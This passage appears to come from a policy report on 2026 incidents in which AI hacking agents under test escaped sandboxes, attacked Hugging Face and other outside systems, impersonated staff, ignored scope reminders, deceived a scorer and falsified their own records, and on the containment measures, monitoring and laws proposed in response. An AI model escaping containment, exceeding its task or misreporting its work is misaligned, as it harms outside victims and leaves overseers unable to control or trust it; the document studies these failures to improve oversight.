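Happe and colleagues describe both the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as sandbox escapes, but Anthropic's models already had internet access. Penetration testing has long included a duty to confirm what a tester can reach before the test starts, so Anthropic's incidents are weak evidence for the argument that existing duties fall short. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence because its agents escaped again after a repair.

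Their other concern is who should answer for the damage. They suggest that the user of an agent, like an employer or another person who delegates work, remains responsible for whatever the agent could foreseeably do. By late 2026 this responsibility is broad, because anyone running a capable hacking agent has good reason to expect that it may act outside its scope. They also discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility, which by default holds everyone who contributed to a harm fully responsible, whatever they intended.

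A developer might build a testing agent with the best safeguards available, and a user might later connect it to a stronger model that gets around them in a way nobody could have anticipated. Happe and colleagues think it would be unfair to blame the developer in hindsight, although the tool did contribute to the harm. The user who changed the model is in a better position to prevent that harm. Existing contracts could deal with this by treating a new model as a change of tester, which would require the client's approval and a fresh check of the agent's limits. It would help if toolmakers followed Happe and colleagues' recommendations to disclose the exact model versions they tested, keep logs, and publish which actions the software is designed to refuse and which it cannot reliably prevent.

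Human approval of each risky step is a less dependable remedy. Research suggests that people tend to go along with an AI's judgment even when it conflicts with their own, and testers who rely on agents may lose the skill to notice a bad decision. An agent can also act on hostile instructions planted on a website, and a tester who approves steps quickly may not notice that the agent's goal has changed.

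### The rules of engagement in the 2026 tests

The table compares the usual clauses in rules of engagement with the published arrangements for three sets of AI tests in the summer of 2026. The contract between Anthropic and Irregular is private and may contain terms that neither company has described.

| Clause | Usual terms for a human tester | OpenAI's ExploitGym test | Anthropic's tests in Irregular's environments | AISI's cyber range test |
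|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lists of permitted and forbidden systems and methods | Only the specified vulnerability | A simulated target, with no limits on where to look for the flag | Named networks to attack and several systems to avoid |
| Authority | Written consent from whoever controls each system | OpenAI's own test systems | Fictional companies, one with nearly the same name as a real one | AISI's own range, with access to an internet full of other people's systems |
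| Stop conditions | Stop if a system fails or the test leaves its scope | Staff could stop the test, but let it continue after an alert in June | Mostly reviewed afterwards, and an abort command failed in one run | No live monitoring designed for the test, though a general security alert led staff to end every run |
| Emergency contact | A named person on each side who is available throughout | On-call staff, whom the agents had no obvious way to reach | No published contact for the model or for outsiders | No published contact for the agents or for outsiders |
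| Data handling | Limits on copying, secure storage and a deletion date | Material from one break-in stayed in a shared service, where later agents used it | No published rule for real data found by accident | No published rule, and agents left reusable accounts for others |
| Liability | Who pays for damage, often with insurance and a cap | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published |

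AISI had the clearest scope of the three, but its agents still went outside it, so a better-written clause would not have been enough without network controls to enforce it. Anthropic's case is different because its instructions set no boundary. A human tester given the same instructions might also have attacked the wrong company, though most would probably have called someone after finding real customers' data.

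The emergency contact clause exists for that call, and agents could easily be given an equivalent. In an ordinary test, the contact can tell the tester within minutes whether an unfamiliar machine belongs to the client. An agent could send the same question to a supervisor, with its connections frozen until someone answers. This would slow down long tests. A reckless agent might also proceed without asking, so the test would still need a monitor with the power to stop it.

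The liability clause is harder to adapt because a contract binds only the parties who sign it. Anthropic and Irregular can agree which of them pays for a damaged database, but the database's owner signed nothing and would have to find out who attacked it before making a claim. Insurance like that required under DORA could ensure there is money to pay the claim, but someone would still have to tell the owner about the attack.

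## Government guidance and proposed laws after the 2026 incidents

AISI, whose agents had targeted real people during a hacking test in July, resumed most of its testing at the end of September 2026. By then the United States had set up voluntary tests of models' hacking ability. Australia published guidance on safe test environments in November. Members of Congress made three proposals for stricter rules, but none had become law by early December. Most of these rules apply when a developer releases a model, so they often don't cover internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

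### What AISI changed before it resumed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it could make three changes. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that several AISI teams had made these changes by 1 October, with support from the NCSC.

It had promised the first two after the incident. Staff must justify any internet access, and network controls then limit it. Monitors watch each run live and can flag or block any action outside the task.

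The last change was to test design. AISI now wants designers to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and to limit in advance how far it could get. It also promised to check that the instructions are correct and that the intended route leads to a solution. In July, nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the open internet against others or to deceive people. AISI says such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

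The network controls are probably the most dependable of these changes because nobody has to interpret what an agent is doing. Monitoring requires that interpretation, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful may get worse as AI develops. Checks on a test's design can also miss flaws. AISI's results from the Zero Energy range, published two months after testing resumed, included the misconfigured router that gave models an unintended path.

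AISI describes this work as a first phase. It had resumed most of its evaluations and had promised to search past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

None of this binds other testers. In October, agents in an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the agents reached no private data.

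### Australia's guidance on test environments

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published its guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November. The guidance covers tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards, but not agents in ordinary use. It is written mainly for the senior leaders who authorise these tests.

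The table lists ASD's main recommendations alongside AISI's changes and a related failure from 2026. The last row shows a measure that AISI adopted but is not among ASD's key actions.

| ASD's recommendation | AISI's closest measure | Related failure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work out beforehand how agents could misuse tools, permissions or network access | Assume that a model may exceed its task, and limit the consequences in advance | OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service |
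| Limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke | None of the three changes deals specifically with credentials | Many of OpenAI's research runs shared one set of credentials until July |
| Rehearse emergency shutdowns, and make sure operators can isolate systems | Monitors that can block an action during a run | OpenAI began stopping runs five and a half hours after an alert on 19 July |
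| Do not rely only on prompts or the model's own safeguards | Containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within bounds | Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder of its scope that came a few turns before a harmful action |
| Fix vulnerabilities and learn from earlier incidents | Search past evaluations for similar behaviour | OpenAI rebuilt its package service and restarted with the same weak design |
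| Not a key action | Check that the task is correctly specified and solvable | Agents with unsolved tasks dominated the message board before the Hugging Face attack |

ASD and AISI agree most clearly that a test has to stay contained even if the model misbehaves. A careful tester would also follow ASD's advice on credentials, which would have helped OpenAI in May and June, and run AISI's check for impossible tasks, which are one reason agents try to leave a test.

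ASD had already issued broader advice in July on using AI agents for cyber defence, recommending detailed logs, checks on third-party tools before use, and more autonomy for agents only as confidence in the controls grows (ASD, 2026). Testers have difficulty following the last recommendation. Testing a model's full hacking ability requires giving it a lot of freedom before anyone knows how it will behave, so containment has to be strongest in the first runs.

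No law in Britain or Australia specifically requires a developer to justify a test's internet connection, watch the run live, confirm that the task has a solution or rehearse a shutdown.

### Britain's voluntary approach

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. AISI wants to work with the industry on better practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but it says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The paper followed the prime minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely.

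AISI's advice has the most relevant subject of the government documents published that autumn, because it deals with development as well as release. The advice is not binding, so a company that ignored it and ran a badly isolated test would not be breaking a rule.

AISI also depends on the companies for access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to compel a developer to share a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that both companies would keep new models from AISI. This was Anthropic's second such refusal in a month.

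The dispute did not end all cooperation. AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so OpenAI had given it access to both. But GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on sale two weeks earlier, and a government can do much less about a dangerous ability if it learns of it after release.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A law on testing before release would give AISI the access it lacks, but it would not necessarily cover the tests a company runs on its own models months earlier.

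### The American tests under Executive Order 14409

The United States also relies on companies to volunteer. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, before any of the summer's incidents were public. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the voluntary testing framework by its deadline and that an official confirmed this in early August.

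The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the framework operates. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides whether a model meets the classified threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer, if participating, for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to its first "trusted partners". These partners get the model before the public does and include companies that run critical infrastructure.

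A high score therefore leads to a period of government access, but the framework does not require the developer to cancel the release or delay it any further. Developers can also decline to take part, though the government has other ways to pressure them. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that refuses a voluntary test might reasonably worry about similar restrictions.

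The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy organisation, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process has the authority and expertise to catch a mistake. It also objects that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether it chose them properly. Critics made a similar complaint about Anthropic's choice of companies for Project Glasswing.

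The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, assess the standards independently. These centres already have secure facilities and staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

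The centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the centres and funds much of their work. The centres could still catch technical errors, but they might hesitate to tell their main customer that its whole approach was wrong. Adding another assessor would also take time, and the government has at most 30 days with each model.

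The federation's proposal would keep the benchmarks secret, so developers could not train on the questions. But the public would have to take the results on trust, even if a research centre had checked them.

The framework would not have applied to most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and so no release would have triggered the 30-day period. The benchmarks measure how well a model can hack, so an accurate score would not show whether the developer had isolated the test properly. Government testers will need the same precautions as everyone else, as AISI found in July.

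### What the EU already requires

The European Union's AI Act has imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

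A code of practice, finished in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show its compliance some other way. The code sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
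- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

On 20 July, OpenAI connected its models with the Hugging Face attack. If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it. The company told the public on 21 July, so meeting that deadline should have been easy.

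The duty may not have covered the whole attack, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI's duty to report may therefore have depended on the roughly 5% of agents in the attack that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the attack to the AI Office.

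The exclusion is narrower for a model that is later sold. The Commission considers a model's life to start with its main training run, and expects developers to manage systemic risk throughout. A test of an unfinished commercial model can therefore fall under the Act, even though a similar test of a pure research model probably does not.

The sandboxes that the code calls for also do little to protect outsiders, as was the case with AISI's sandbox in July. They are meant to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere, which mainly protects the developer's property.

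The US radio station WDEZ carried a report that European regulators were in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI after the incidents. Those talks may settle whether the Act covers attacks that begin in a test.

### What California already requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies more clearly to unreleased models. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

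These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risks from using their own models internally, such as a model getting around its oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

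Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

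A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nothing published about the 2026 test incidents comes near that scale, and nobody is known to have been hurt, so the first three kinds do not apply.

Only the fourth plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, because the agents tried to deceive a scorer and falsified parts of their own records. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI could not easily rely on that exemption because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. OpenAI could instead argue that the falsifications were small and obvious, and did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

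The EU's reporting duty applies to less serious harm but leaves out many unreleased models. California's covers those models but applies only to far greater harm or a particular kind of deception. If an agent quietly broke into a small company's database during a test of a research model, the incident might not have to be reported under either.

Older data protection law does not reliably fill this gap. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that suffers a breach of personal data must usually tell its regulator within 72 hours of discovering it. When a test goes wrong, that duty falls mainly on the victim, who may not have noticed the intrusion. A simple improvement would be to require anyone who runs a hacking agent to tell the owner of any outside system the agent enters, even if the model is not on sale and the damage is small.

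### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim and said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The list was still a draft, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final version took effect.

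The draft would cover a company that deploys a restricted model on servers abroad, but not foreigners who use a model hosted in China through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American order against Anthropic, by contrast, restricted foreigners' online access.

China's draft would do little about the autumn attacks. It exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, which would include the copies of Artex in circulation. It also does not cover online access, including access to the DeepSeek models that many Artex attackers used. A new open-source hacking framework might need a licence if its technology were on the final list, although under the draft, open-source exports would have a simpler procedure.

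An internal test in China would not be an export, so if an agent escaped from the test and attacked a company abroad, the controls on transferring the model would mostly not cover the attack.

### Three proposals in Congress

The three American proposals would turn parts of the voluntary system into law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53's duties on internal use could continue.

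The proposed laws differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let a regulator examine a model and block it if it were dangerous, but would set no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet beforehand.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is much stronger than Executive Order 14409, under which a developer may ignore the result. The requirement might have changed how OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, since the company judged its own safeguards. But it would not have applied to the research model in the Hugging Face attack.

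The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, offers the most oversight of internal tests. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could in principle see a test before or while it went wrong. An evaluator at OpenAI might have objected when staff let the test continue on 27 June, but the objection would have mattered only if the company had to act on it. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

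It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, a company like the Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents took over would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless. The new liability could make its claim easier to prove and give developers a financial reason to isolate their tests, including tests of models they never plan to sell.

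Liability is harder to assign when someone other than the developer set up the test, as Irregular and AISI did for Anthropic's models. If Anthropic had to pay for all the damage, a contractor or government tester would have less reason to be careful, but if it had to pay for none, developers could avoid liability by sending their riskiest tests to someone else. One solution would be to let the victim claim from the developer, which can afford to pay, and let the developer recover a share from whoever set up the test.

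Liability also helps only victims who know whom to sue. It would work better alongside a duty to notify them.

Opponents of strict rules worry that such rules favour the largest companies. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called that plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means rules that an industry shapes for its own benefit, often because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. The objection applies equally to the bills, which share several elements of Amodei's plan. It is weaker against the liability rule, under which the companies whose agents do the most damage would pay the most.

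All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, which is another obstacle because the Trump administration has sought a single national standard to replace differing state rules.

People who want stricter rules also have reason to be disappointed, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed the act in early December 2026, most of them would not have begun until June 2028. If developers kept releasing models at the 2026 pace, they could release several generations before the evaluators were in place.

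In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger, unreleased model to help build the next one. That would give the company time to study the model before using it widely inside its own research systems. But the early tests would take place during the wait, so they would still need proper containment.

### Terms for evaluators inside companies

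Several companies had already accepted the idea of outside evaluators by September, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and others publicly backed it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, then set out five conditions for making the arrangement credible. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA.

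The signatories want evaluators to be independent, so an AI company should not own them, do significant other business with them, or make their payment depend on the findings. They want companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. A company could redact material only for a limited time and to protect specified interests, such as security or customers' privacy. Evaluators should also be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, and should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

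The METR and Redwood Research review of the Hugging Face attack did not meet the letter's conditions on access and transparency. The reviewers could not run the research model or assess OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information.

Equal access would have let them run the model, but it also creates a security risk. Peter Williams had broad access to Trenchant's network when he stole its exploits, and each evaluator with a senior employee's access is another person who could do the same or lose a password. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls for shared access rules that guard against theft and tampering while still allowing outside tests. A company could largely achieve both aims by having evaluators work on its own machines, logging what they do, and requiring a second person to approve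 anything that leaves the building.

The letter has no legal force. Its signatories suggest making the conditions routine through AEF-1, a standard set of terms that METR and other evaluators have begun to use. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are already expected to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but the code does not define "appropriate", so a regulator could use a definition from the letter or the standard.

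The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government, so they would not rely on a company for funding, but some of the other conditions would be harder to meet. Government evaluators could classify their findings, as the NSA's testers do with their benchmarks, and a new administration could replace them or tell them to look at something else. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring a public summary after each serious incident and by letting independent organisations work alongside the government's staff.
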